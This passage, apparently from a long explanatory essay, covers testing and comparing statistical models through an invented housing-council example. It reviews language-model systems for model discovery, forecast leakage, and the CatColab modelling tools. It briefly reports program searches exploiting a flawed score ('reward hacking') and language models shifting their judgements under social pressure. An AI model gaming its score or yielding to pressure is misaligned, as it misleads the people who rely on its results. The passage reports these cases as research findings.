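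A better way to choose between such programs is to try an action for which they predict different results. In his May paper, Rodionov suggests having several agents build models independently, or telling one agent to look for actions that could prove its model wrong. An agent in a game can try such an action within seconds. The council would have to find a quiet town that had built heavily, or build heavily itself.

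Exact replay also works only because these games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. In the council's probabilistic program, two years with the same demand and the same building can differ by two percentage points by chance alone. A program that reproduced ten years of real rents exactly would almost certainly have fitted the random variation as well as the causes, and would probably do badly in the eleventh year. A search for a statistical model of such data has to allow for error, and the resulting model has to be tested on held-out years.

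## Testing a model against data and revising it

Exact replay won't work for rents, so the council must check whether the differences between its program's output and the record look like chance. Statisticians do this with a procedure called Box's loop, after George Box, who described it with William Hunter in 1962.

### Box's loop

The loop has four steps.

1. Propose a model.
2. Fit it, which means using the data to find plausible values for its unknown numbers.
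3. Criticise it, by generating artificial data from the fitted model and looking for ways in which they differ from the real data.
4. Revise the model to remove the difference, and start again.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the number of homes in the quiet town has grown 1% a year for the past ten years. Rents rose 1% a year for the first four years, stayed flat for the next three, and rose 2% a year for the last three. The council proposes that the rent change is d − b plus luck, where luck is −1, 0 or +1 with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, drawn independently each year.

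Luck moves rents by at most one percentage point, so d = 2 is the only value that fits both the flat years and the 2% years. The fitted model looks good. It correctly predicts the average rise of 1%, and each of the three outcomes occurred about as often as the model predicts.

The third step, a posterior predictive check, compares simulated records with the real one on a chosen statistic. "Posterior" refers to what the modeller believes about the unknown numbers after seeing the data. If several values of d were still plausible, each simulation would draw one of them according to its probability. The council simulates 1,000 ten-year records and counts how often in each one a year's rent change equals the previous year's. The real record has seven such repeats out of a possible nine. The simulated records average 3.4, and only about 26 of the 1,000 have seven or more.

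Runs of good or bad years therefore seem to last longer than the model allows, but the check does not show why. The council might revise the model so that demand shifts when an employer arrives or leaves and then stays at its new level. It could then fit the revised model and run the check again.

A check on the average rise would have found nothing wrong, so the choice of statistic matters. But trying many statistics makes a false alarm more likely. If a correct model fails each check 5% of the time, it will fail at least one of twenty independent checks 64% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of checks, which here would lower it from 5% to 0.25%. If the council had tried twenty statistics before it noticed the repeats, its result of 2.6% would be only a hint, and it should look for the same pattern in other towns.

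### Language models as modellers and critics

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, used language models to automate the loop for real datasets. The language model writes each candidate model as a probabilistic program. Li, Fox and Goodman chose probabilistic programs partly because general-purpose inference methods can fit them, whereas other kinds of model may each need their own method.

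A language model can also criticise a model, but it may report faults that don't exist. To filter these out, *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) has the language model propose summary statistics that might expose a discrepancy, such as the count of repeated years, and then uses a hypothesis test to check whether the discrepancy is larger than chance would produce. When the researchers planted discrepancies between models and datasets, the system found them without reporting false ones. Its criticisms also helped a language model improve on models that people had designed for real datasets. However, the test can only check statistics that the language model proposes, so the fault in the council's model would go unnoticed if the language model never proposed counting repeated years.

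### Google's search for better programs

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that repeats a similar loop hundreds or thousands of times. The user supplies data and a score to optimize. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the language model rewrites it using the score and the program's output.

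ERA keeps every program it has tried and can go back to any of them. To choose which one to rewrite next, it takes the program with the highest value of

r + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + v)

Here r depends on the program's rank among the n programs so far, v is the number of visits to that program, and N is the total number of visits to all programs. Each rewrite of a program counts as a visit to it and to all its ancestors. The constant c sets the weight of exploration, and a value of 1 worked well. As a good program gains descendants, the second term gradually reduces its advantage, so ERA sometimes selects a less-visited program and can leave a line of revisions that has stopped improving. Scores usually levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

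On a flu forecasting task, Aygün and colleagues compared searches of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same language model. The search did better with all five language models, by 21% with Gemini 3.1 Pro but by less than 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores are from validation data, so they measure how well each method searched and may overstate how well the programs would forecast new data.

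ERA can also start from published ideas. The researchers gave it short descriptions of existing COVID-19 forecasting methods, then had it combine the methods in pairs. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both of the methods they combined. Many of the successful ones paired historical averages or recent trends with a more complex method.

ERA differs from Box's loop mainly in the criticism step. Its search relies chiefly on a single score, which shows that one program forecasts better than another but does not identify what is wrong with either. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive software from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causal mechanisms. For example, a program that forecasts hospital admissions accurately may have no way to represent school closures.

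### The COVID-19 forecasts

ERA's COVID-19 results show how hard it is to test a forecasting model on past data. Each week, research teams send forecasts of hospital admissions to a hub coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines them into an ensemble. The forecasts cover 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. The hub grades the forecasts with the weighted interval score, where lower is better and forecasts are penalized for missing the outcome and for giving needlessly wide ranges.

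Aygün and colleagues tested ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA selected a program based on data from the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast the following weeks. Its average score was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the ensemble's 29.1 (lower is better).

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) attributes nearly all of this gain to a leak. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the first number for a week may be badly wrong. The teams behind the ensemble had to use those early numbers, whereas ERA had the figures as they stood on 1 May 2025. Aygün and colleagues mention in their methods that they ignored this difference. Bracher and Funk took the original forecasts, which the Google team shared, and sorted them by how much the latest figure available at the time of each forecast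 later changed.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA's advantage was largest where the figures changed most, and it had none where they hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of the total gain. The middle rows don't fall steadily, so the table doesn't rule out a small real advantage, but the tie in the first row is hard to explain if ERA was 11% better. Matching the ensemble would still be a good result, as Bracher and Funk acknowledge.

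In a later trial, the Google team avoided the problem by submitting its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) covers the team's forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus during the 2025–26 season. An ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles. According to Google Research, co-author Nicholas Reich also runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. However, forecasts submitted in advance leave little room for favourable treatment.

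Bracher and Funk see no conflict between this success and their criticism, because Google had substantially revised the method, which now combined many models instead of selecting one, and because relative performance varies between seasons. The real-time trial is therefore much better evidence that AI-written programs can compete with the best human forecasts than the 11% figure is.

### Choosing the next experiment

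Forecasters of hospital admissions must take the data as they come, but a modeller can often choose what to observe next. The standard way to choose is by expected information gain. Uncertainty about which model is right has an entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each model. Two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected gain from an experiment e is the average fall in entropy over its possible results y:

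EIG(e) = E[ H(before) − H(after seeing y) ]

Suppose the council gives equal probability to d − b and to the rival model, in which building has no effect on rents. Luck works as before, and the council can pay for a study of one more town.

| Town to study | Prediction of d − b | Prediction of the rival | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booming, added 4% | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% | 0 bits |
| Quiet, added 1% | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% | 0 bits |
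| Quiet, added 2% | −1% to 1% | 0% to 2% | 0.31 bits |
| Quiet, added 3% | −2% to 0% | 0% to 2% | 0.75 bits |
| Quiet, added 4% | −3% to −1% | 0% to 2% | 1 bit |

For the town that added 2%, there is a 25% chance of a result that only one model allows (−1% or 2%), which would rule out the other model. Otherwise the result is 0% or 1%, which makes one model twice as likely as the other and leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain is 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits.

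The calculation assumes that one of the two candidate models is right. If both are wrong, an experiment with an expected gain of zero might reveal this, because its result could match neither model's prediction.

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, used expected information gain to grade how well language models choose experiments. They wrote ten simulated environments as probabilistic programs, on subjects including dugong growth, predators and prey, and moral dilemmas. Each model ran up to ten experiments per environment, and the researchers compared its choices with the best of 100 random experiments. GPT-4o came closest to that standard among the six models tested. More informative experiments did not always go with better predictions. For example, one version of Qwen predicted well in some environments although its experiments were less informative.

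The language models had more trouble with revision. After ten experiments, they often predicted better without being told what the data were about. Models given that background sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around a central point, and kept it as more results came in. In an environment about choosing between a reward now and a larger one later, GPT-4o's errors grew with more experiments. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical programs did not reliably help, because it tended to pick forms that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

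BoxingGym also tests whether a language model's findings are useful to others. The model explains what it has learned, and a second model that has seen no experiments must make predictions from the explanation alone. The second model did worse than the first, so the explanations had left something out. A council could run the same test by asking an outsider to make predictions from its written model.

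All these language models are now old. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) tested a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, in a system that limits it to proposing models. Numerical software fits the models, weighs them against one another, and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best model predicts a new result badly, the software prompts the language model for more candidates. In one simulated chemical reaction, this happened after 6 experiments and again after 15, and the second round produced a model with much lower error.

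Murphy tested the system on simulated enzyme reactions, virtual diabetes patients and neurons. Five of the six kinds of neuron had a non-standard mechanism, which makes it harder for a language model to succeed by recalling a textbook. The system predicted the effects of new interventions on the neurons better than GPT-5.6 Luna did when it answered directly from the data. The advantage remained even when Luna had the results of experiments the system had chosen, so better experiments do not explain all of it. The system also used computation for fitting and simulation that Luna did not have, and Murphy does not claim the comparison was equal in that respect.

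The neuron examples also show why a model has to represent chance. In one example, the prediction error was 0.38 for models that included random variation in the neuron and 7.41 for models that left it out. In another test, a method that ignored strong random variation confidently selected the wrong mechanism.

### How revision goes wrong

Adding an exception is the easiest way to make a failing model fit the data. The council's model could pass its check with a rule that rents stay flat in years five to seven, but the rule would not help predict rents in year eleven. A modeller can detect this problem by writing down what else the exception predicts before looking at the data. If a councillor blames the closure of a mill for the flat years, rents should also have stalled in a neighbouring town that relied on the same mill. *EvoBelief* (2026) builds this method into an AI agent. Each rival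 hypothesis must come with a prediction before the test runs, so one measurement can support one hypothesis and count against another.

Repeated search can fail in a subtler way, by picking a model that was only lucky on the held-out data. Suppose 1,000 worthless programs each guess at random whether rents will rise faster or slower than average in each of ten held-out years. There is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, but such a program should get only about five of the next ten right. Once a search has used the held-out years to pick a program, measuring how good that program is requires data that played no part in the search. Aygün and colleagues did this for a genetics task, where ERA searched with one dataset and the researchers reported results on six others. For COVID-19, they reported that 14 strategies beat the CDC ensemble, but some of the 14 may have done so by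 luck, because the researchers had tested more than 30 strategies on forecasts from only three weeks.

A search can also exploit a flaw in the score. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this "reward hacking". They also used an automated judge to check whether programs still followed the epidemiological theory they were supposed to implement, which a forecasting score cannot show.

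Leaks through training text are harder to find than the one in ERA's hospital data. A language model may have been trained on text about last year's rents, much as one had apparently memorized a standard causal diagram. Aygün and colleagues report that the maintainers of a forecasting benchmark had to redefine one of its categories in August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into the training of general forecasting models. The council can prompt the system for the figures without supplying any data, though a failure to produce them doesn't prove that they had no influence. Comparing its accuracy on periods before and after its training data ends is more informative, if the two periods were equally hard to predict. Forecasting future events avoids leaks from both training text and later revisions, but the council then has to wait for the outcomes.

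AI agents can also revise too little or too much in response to new evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) cites work that found scientific agents can struggle to revise their hypotheses when the evidence contradicts them. To address this, it keeps several competing causal models and revises them after each round of experiments. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that agents asked to plan their research went from hypotheses to tests to evidence to further hypotheses without ever stating a belief and updating it. The paper's protocol requires the agent to link each change of belief to a specific piece of evidence.

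Such a record helps to expose a large change made for a poor reason. Suppose a system gives d − b a probability of 70%, and a letting agent then says that new flats never lower rents. If letting agents would say this 80% of the time when building has no effect, and 60% of the time when it does lower rents, the probability should fall to

0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 64%

A system that drops to 30% has treated the remark as more than five times as likely under the rival model. The council can also test for this directly by giving the system a confident but irrelevant argument, first for one model and then for the other. If its probabilities shift each time toward the model just argued for, it is responding to pressure. Chang found that language models do this when people challenge their causal judgements.

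### What agreement with data can establish

A model might pass every one of these checks and still be false. In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can establish that a numerical model of a natural system is true. They were writing about the earth sciences, where people use groundwater models, for example, to judge whether a site is safe.

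They argued that such proof is possible only in a closed system, where everything relevant is known. Groundwater flows through rock that nobody has fully measured, so modellers have to fill the gaps with assumptions. If the model's prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. If it succeeds, the model may still be wrong, because different models can give the same result and two errors can cancel out. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that successful predictions can support a model. They objected to calling it "verified" or "validated" because that implies the matter is settled.

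Housing markets are open systems too. Suppose that demand in the quiet town is really 1.5 instead of 2, and that each point of building takes half a point off rents instead of a whole point. While the town adds 1% a year, the true change is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1%, and the council's model gives 2 − 1 = 1%. The two errors cancel every year, so a century of such data would not reveal them. If the town adds 4%, rents will fall by 0.5% instead of the 2% that the council expects.

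This standard would rule out certainty about any scientific theory, so it may be too strict for a council, which needs only a model that is good enough for its decision. But the council still has to show that the model is good enough for adding 4%, and a good record at 1% does not show this. Murphy similarly scores his own system on its predictions for interventions it has not tried, rather than on whether it found the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can have similar effects. He adds that a limited number of such tests does not establish what causes what.

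Testing can still show that a model is wrong in a particular way, as the repeated years did. It can show that one model forecasts better than another under stated conditions, as the real-time hospital forecasts did for Google's ensemble. Over time, it can also show the conditions under which a model has worked. The council might record that its model forecast rents to within one point in 11 of 12 quiet towns, that it made every forecast in advance, and that none of those towns added more than 2%. Anyone who wants to use the model for a plan to add 4% can then see that the plan is outside the tested range.

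## Comparing rival models, including models in different terms

Several models may have equally good records for small amounts of building but lead to different conclusions about a plan to add 4%. If they all predict rents, the council can use probability theory to weigh them against one another. It needs other methods when one model predicts rents and another is about what sort of place the town should be.

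### Two models of the same quantity

Suppose model A is the council's equation, in which each 1% of homes added takes 1% off rents. In model B, each 1% takes only 0.2% off rents, because newcomers take most of the homes. The council permits 5% more homes in a pilot district, and rents there end the year 4% below those in comparable districts that added none. Model A predicted a gap of 5%, and model B predicted 1%. (All the numbers are again invented.)

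Rents in similar districts also drift apart for reasons unrelated to building. Say these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability density of a gap y, under a model that predicts m, is then proportional to

exp(−(y − m)² / (2 × 2²))

Model A missed by 1 point, which gives exp(−1/8). Model B missed by 3 points, which gives exp(−9/8). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

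exp(−1/8) / exp(−9/8) = e ≈ 2.7

The result is therefore 2.7 times as likely under model A as under model B. Using Bayes' rule, the council multiplies its prior odds on the models by this ratio. Even odds become 2.7 to 1, so the probability of model A rises from 50% to 2.7/3.7, or 73%. A councillor who had thought model B four times as likely as model A would raise the probability of model A from 20% to 40% and still favour B.

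The answer depends heavily on the standard deviation. If it were 4 points, the ratio would be only 1.3 and the probability of model A 56%. The calculation also assumes that the comparison was fair. If the council picked a district where rents were already falling, building did not cause all of the 4% gap. If the new homes drew tenants away from the comparable districts, rents fell there too, and the gap understates the effect.

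The calculation also compares the models only with each other. If rents in the pilot district had ended 3% above the others, model B's probability would have risen to 99.8%, even though a result that high had only about a 2% chance under model B. The council should therefore also run a predictive check on each model separately.

### Penalties for complexity

In a third model, C, each 1% of homes lowers rents by between 0% and 2%, with every value equally likely before the pilot. At 0.8%, model C fits the pilot exactly, which neither rival does. But a model with an adjustable number can nearly always be made to fit better than one without, so its good fit is weaker evidence for it.

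Bayesian model comparison allows for this by averaging the fit over all the parameter values the model permitted before anyone saw the data. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood.

| Model | Predicted gap | Marginal likelihood of a 4% gap | Probability if all three start equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.176 | 52% |
| B | 1% | 0.065 | 19% |
| C | anything from 0% to 10% | 0.098 | 29% |

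At its best value, model C would score 0.199, but most of its values fit worse and pull down the average. Averaging therefore penalizes flexibility without a separate rule. The size of the penalty depends on the range of values the modeller chose at the start. If model C had allowed anything from 0% to 4% per point of building, its score would have halved to 0.049 and it would have fallen behind model B, without any new evidence about rents. Modellers need to justify such ranges before they see the data.

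Two common shortcuts start from the best fit and add a penalty for each adjustable number. If L is the likelihood at the best fit, q the number of adjustable numbers and n the number of observations, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

AIC = 2q − 2 ln L

BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L

and lower is better. An extra number has to raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the AIC, and by more than ½ ln n, or 1.5 for 20 districts, to improve the BIC.

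The AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data of the same kind. The BIC approximates the marginal likelihood when there are many observations. If the true model is among the candidates, the BIC will almost certainly select it once there are enough data, whereas the AIC may still select a model with an unnecessary parameter. If all the candidates are false, as models of a housing market probably are, the AIC may suit the council better because it measures expected predictive performance.

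### Averaging instead of choosing

The council doesn't have to choose a single model. With only A and B, it could weight each prediction by that model's probability, which is called Bayesian model averaging. For a plan to add 4%, model A predicts rents 4% lower than with no building and model B predicts 0.8%, so the average is

0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 0.8 = 3.1%

Neither model predicts the average of 3.1%. If the plan is worth its cost only when rents end at least 2% lower, the council should look at the 73% chance of that happening, which the average doesn't show.

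The probabilities of A and B add up to 100%, so the method assumes that one of them is true. Suppose instead that each 1% increase in homes lowers rents by 0.7%. Districts that add 5% will then have an average gap of 3.5%, which is closer to A's prediction than to B's, and each new pilot will typically multiply the odds on A by about 1.6. After 20 pilots, the odds will be around 22,000 to 1. The council's average will be almost exactly A's 5%, which is 1.5 percentage points too high, and more pilots will make the council more confident in that figure.

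Stacking avoids this by choosing the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate. The analyst leaves out one district, fits each model to the others, and uses it to predict the one left out. The analyst repeats this for every district, then chooses the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimize the combined prediction's squared errors. With many pilots, the weights here would be close to 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, because 0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 3.5.

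These weights are not the probabilities that each model is true. Model A has a weight of 0.625, but in this example it is certainly false. Stacking can work without a true model among the candidates, as long as new cases resemble those used to set the weights. If building has less effect as more homes go up, weights from districts that added 5% will give poor predictions for a town that adds 20%. Stacking also cannot predict anything outside the range of its candidates' predictions, so if building actually raised rents, no mixture of A and B would predict it.

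It is also not much use with only one pilot. A weight of 0.75 on model A reproduces the 4% gap exactly, but the council has no other district on which to test that weight. For now, the council is better off with the 73%, as long as it remembers that both models may be wrong.

### The models people do not state

None of this helps when a resident tells the council its traffic survey is flawed, but his real objection is that the street he grew up in should stay as it is. He has made no prediction about rents, so there is no likelihood ratio between his view and model A.

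Kevin Carlson, a mathematician at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, thinks most public arguments are like this. His essay *The Sun is Good* (Topos Institute, 2025) uses "world model" for any way a person organizes part of the world for themselves. An equation for GDP counts, and so does a feeling that somebody can't be trusted. Many of these models have therefore never been written down.

Carlson's main example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who disagree about sunscreen. Alice thinks people should wear it every day and talks about acquaintances who tanned and later died of skin cancer. Bob cites studies that attribute most of the deadly risk to childhood sunburn. Underneath the argument, Alice believes that if Bob cared about her, he would listen without quibbling over statistics. Bob hates to feel forced into anything and has an almost religious sense that the sun is good. In Carlson's longer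 version of *The Sun is Good*, Alice also worries about wrinkles and Bob about looking pale. Carlson drew a diagram of each person's model, and thinks Alice could have seen from the diagrams that Bob never denied that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. The couple might then have talked about the sensitive points first.

He only imagines that the conversation would have gone better. Some people also hide their reasons on purpose. A homeowner who doesn't want poorer neighbours has good reason to keep talking about traffic, even when shown a better diagram.

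Carlson also argues that a model is a claim about what deserves attention. This seems true of the council's equation. Its only outcome is rents, so officials who adopt it will collect figures on rents and may never ask about daylight or about elderly residents who lose their neighbours. He also says that in practice such a claim can't be distinguished from a claim about what is real. That is harder to accept, because someone can leave daylight out of a model without denying that tall buildings cast shadows.

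One of his larger examples is a zoning policy for Berkeley, to which he wants everyone with a stake to be able to contribute. He thinks that choosing participants by lot, as for a jury, would help with the large number of people and their reluctance to take part. It would not help with combining a view such as "Berkeley should never change" with a quantitative forecast of house prices. A city can require everyone to use one approved modelling language and then add up the scores, but this excludes people who cannot write in it and makes those who can overconfident. The city can instead accept plain-text comments, which anyone can write, but then nobody can tell how the officials combined them, and the most insistent people with access to the decision-maker may get their way.

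Carlson wants AI to help people state their own models. A language model would suggest changes to a person's model, written in a well-specified modelling language, and the person would choose among them. He does not want the AI to supply a consensus model, because he thinks language models mostly reproduce what a typical author of long online texts takes to be real. He would have a person present any viewpoint that belongs in the discussion.

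His description leaves out the later stages of training, but those stages reflect the developers' choices, not the town's, so they don't remove his worry. Letting people pick from suggestions may not remove it either. If all five suggestions on a resident's screen come from the conventional view of housing, the resident can choose freely among them and still end up with that view.

### Whether there is a ground truth

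The essay's most disputable claim is that there is no "ground truth" to compare models with. Carlson rejects the usual idea that a model approximates the world. He follows the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer in holding that our models are the only objects, and that the world in itself is not an object.

Yet he also says models can be wrong, and gives the claim that vaccines cause autism as an example. He would turn the claim into a range of quantitative models, each specifying how many vaccinations cause how many cases after how long, and argue that no reasonable choice of numbers makes them work. In his view, this compares one model with another without consulting a ground truth.

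But something has to make a choice of numbers unreasonable. He says he could produce observations that contradict the claim, and these would include the rates of autism diagnosis among vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Neither side can choose those rates. Once he accepts them as evidence against a model, he has accepted most of what people ordinarily mean by checking it against the truth.

A weaker version of his claim still holds, because observations depend on definitions that people can dispute. In the pilot district, someone had to decide whether "rents" meant advertised rents or the rents that existing tenants pay, and which districts were comparable. There is no neutral description of the whole town to check model A against, but the likelihood ratio can be used without one if supporters of A and B agree in advance on what to measure. The result can then go against either side.

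Carlson expects the other person to switch to a different kind of evidence, such as three friends whose babies seemed healthy until some months after their injections. He considers statistics and anecdotes incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale, and says it is almost impossible to argue people out of what they know from friends. He may be right about persuasion, but a statistician can still weigh the anecdote. In many countries nearly all babies are vaccinated, so some will show their first signs of autism in the following months even if vaccines have no effect. Stories like these are about as likely under either model, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

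Bob's feeling that the sun is good is different, because no measurement can confirm or refute it. The same person often holds both this kind of belief and the testable kind. The resident who wants his street to stay as it is may also expect older neighbours to move away if it changes. The council can test that expectation and add "older residents who leave" to its model as an outcome. However good its forecasts become, the council still has to weigh his wish to keep the street as it is when making its decision.

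Carlson's colleagues still seem to aim for truth. The Topos Institute's *CatColab* page describes software that should combine people's models as automatically "as is consistent with finding truth".

### How CatColab works

CatColab is a web application where several people can build a model together. It is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects, the arrows between them and how the arrows combine. Users do not need to know category theory, but the Topos Institute's earlier modelling software required it, and *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) says this kept the audience small.

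A user works through up to four steps.

1. Choose a modelling language. For each one, CatColab holds a formal description, called a theory or a logic, of what a model may contain. The theory of causal loop diagrams allows variables and signed arrows, and determines the sign of a chain of arrows.
2. Write a model in that language by filling in boxes. An arrow has to start and end at things the user has already declared, and they must be of the right kind.
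3. For some languages, add data. Carlson (2025), in *CatColab 0.2*, gives the example of a model that describes novels, novelists and how they relate, which he then fills with particular nineteenth-century books and authors. The software calls this an instance of the model.
4. Run an analysis. Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, defines this as turning a model or an instance into a program, for example one that simulates the model or sets up a database.

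Because the languages have formal descriptions, the software can relate one model to another through a structure-preserving map. For two causal loop diagrams, such a map sends each variable to a variable, and each arrow to an arrow or chain of arrows with the same sign between the corresponding variables. CatColab finds feedback loops by looking for ways to map a small diagram, in which X raises Y and Y raises X, into the user's model. In the town's diagram, X could map to homes added and Y to new residents. The arrow from X to Y then maps to the arrow from homes to residents, and the arrow from Y to X maps to the chain from residents through rents to homes. Every sign is positive, so the software has found the reinforcing loop.

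The same approach shows that models from unrelated fields can have the same form. Molecular biologists draw regulatory networks, in which genes promote or inhibit one another. These networks are mathematically the same as causal loop diagrams, so CatColab can use the same code for both.

Users can also build large models from small ones. The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) shows a two-variable diagram of predators and prey, which a user can insert once for foxes and rabbits and again for rabbits and grass. The two copies share the rabbit variable. In that release, this worked only for the simpler modelling languages.

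### A small translation

Moving a model from one language to another also requires a rule stating what each kind of element becomes. Topos Institute gives a simple rule for turning a stock-and-flow diagram into a causal loop diagram. The stock-and-flow diagram must mark each flow with a plus if a larger source stock speeds up the flow, or a minus if it slows the flow down. The rule keeps the stocks as variables, turns the flows into signed arrows, and drops the links that show which other stocks affect a flow.

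Here it is on a small part of a housing model, with three stocks and one flow.

| Part of the model | Stock-and-flow diagram | Causal loop diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Households looking for a home, households housed, empty homes | Three stocks | Three variables |
| Moving in | A flow from "looking" to "housed", marked + | looking → housed (+) |
| Effect of empty homes on moving in | A link from "empty homes" to the flow | Nothing |

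The translated diagram correctly shows that more households looking leads to more households housed. But "empty homes" now has no arrows, so anyone relying on the diagram would conclude that building homes doesn't affect how many households find one. The diagram also no longer shows that households leave one stock when they enter the other, and it has no rates or starting numbers.

Translating back does not recover the original model's one link. Topos describes two automatic ways to translate back, either linking every stock to every flow or adding no links. For this model, the first gives three links and the second gives none.

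A modeller working by hand might use a different rule that makes "moving in" a separate variable. More households looking or more empty homes would then increase moving in, which would raise the number housed and lower the number looking. This keeps the effect of empty homes but still loses the quantities. Choosing a rule is therefore part of the modelling, and the council should choose one that keeps whatever its question depends on. With a formal rule, anyone can look up what it drops, which they can't do if a language model paraphrases the diagram.

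Topos does not claim that translations are faithful. In 2024 it described them as planned, and in February 2025 Carlson still listed moving models to richer languages as a coming feature. The January 2026 announcement of version 0.4 does not list that feature among the new ones. Work on the mathematics has continued; *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), for example, uses category theory to compare system dynamics diagrams of the same type and of different types.

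A formal rule also can't establish whether "rents" in the council's model and "housing costs" in a tenants' group's model are the same thing, because it works only on form. Someone who knows both models has to decide that first.

### Language models in a constrained language

Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, an essay on the CatColab project, argues that formal languages become more useful as LLMs write more of the models. A spreadsheet accepts almost anything, so a careless change can break an assumption that the designer never wrote down. With a stricter language, the software can reject many such changes. The essay proposes strict languages that users can alter when the rules get in the way.

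Its example uses public data on airline journeys, with separate tables for whole tickets, for one direction of a ticket, and for single flights. A user first asks a language model for a loose description of the tables and how they connect, then tightens it. A constraint might require a flight to belong to the same ticket as the journey direction it is part of. CatColab's type checker, an ordinary program, tests each constraint against every row. The essay reports, without giving figures, that language models were good at proposing plausible constraints and that many, but not all, of these held in the data.

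For the town, a constraint might be that every new home in the records has a planning permit. The type checker could find the exceptions, including any that a language model introduced while tidying the records. The council still needs evidence such as the pilot district to find out whether a claimed cause is false, because the type checker could not detect that.

CatColab also does not yet check everything it stores. In July 2026, Cuffaro described a new kind of instance, for physical simulations, that it stores without checking because the researchers do not fully understand the mathematics.

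### A prototype for live world models

Another small team, influenced by the Topos Institute, has built a prototype that relies much more on language models. Its developers want software to adapt to what people mean, so that people don't have to learn a fixed notation. They call such models "live". The prototype works only with causal loop diagrams and has three main operations.

- Translate restates someone else's model in the user's own terms. A psychologist could use it to read a neuroscientist's diagram, for instance.
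- Threads suggests extensions, one step at a time. The language model receives a description of the current diagram and proposes ways to clarify, expand or rearrange it, and the user can type a direction for it to follow.
- Steal borrows part of another model. The user says which mechanism is of interest and how it should connect, and the software links the relevant variables.

Suppose the council wants to borrow from a transport planner's diagram, in which a larger population increases traffic, traffic makes journeys longer, and longer journeys discourage people from moving in. Steal might connect the planner's "population" to the council's "new residents". The council's model would then gain a balancing loop, in which traffic eventually limits the number of new residents. CatColab can join two models by a formal rule, but a user must first specify which variables match. The prototype guesses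 the match from what the variables mean.

It can also match terms incorrectly. If it connected the planner's "people who want to move in" to the council's "new residents", it would treat people who want a home as people who have found one, and the combined diagram would look as tidy as a correct one. The developers acknowledge that language models are unreliable and that the accuracy of a borrowed part depends on the size of the models. The council could have the prototype suggest matches, approve them one by one, and then use software that follows fixed rules to join the diagrams.

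### Evidence from users

There is very little evidence that either tool helps people to understand one another or to make better decisions. The prototype's developers tried it on friends in semi-structured tests, but their account gives no results. In January 2026, Topos Institute wrote that CatColab was ready for "serious conversations" with experts about what they need. One occasion for these was a workshop that month on modelling pandemics. The American Institute of Mathematics' announcement, *Formal scientific modeling*, invited epidemiologists, psychologists, economists and others. It lists the workshop's questions but does not report what happened.

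Epidemiologists influenced the earlier software. According to *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), a team used it to recreate part of the UK's main COVID-19 model in a notation called Petri nets. Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li, two epidemiologists who had helped run COVID-19 modelling in Canada, pointed out that people in public health more often use stock-and-flow diagrams. They then worked with the developers on a package for those diagrams. Their involvement shows that some experts found the approach worth their time, but not how the software compares with the tools they already had.

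Carlson acknowledges that the work is at an early stage. He says that anybody could write software to draw diagrams like Alice's and Bob's without advanced mathematics, and that he would rather have shown a zoning policy for Berkeley but had not worked one out. The approach still needs testing, which could be done in a town with a real planning dispute. Some groups of residents would use CatColab or the prototype, and others would use pen and paper with a good facilitator. Each resident would then explain an opponent's model, and the opponent would judge whether the explanation was right.

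## Using a model to answer what-if questions and to plan

The council is now considering a plan to permit 10% more homes across the town. It wants rents to end up at least 5% lower than they would be without the plan. Model A, in which each 1% of homes takes 1% off rents, predicts a 10% fall. Model B, in which each 1% takes off only 0.2%, predicts a 2% fall. Since the pilot, the council has given model A a probability of 73%. (The sums of money below are invented, like the town's other numbers.)

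### From a question to a range of outcomes

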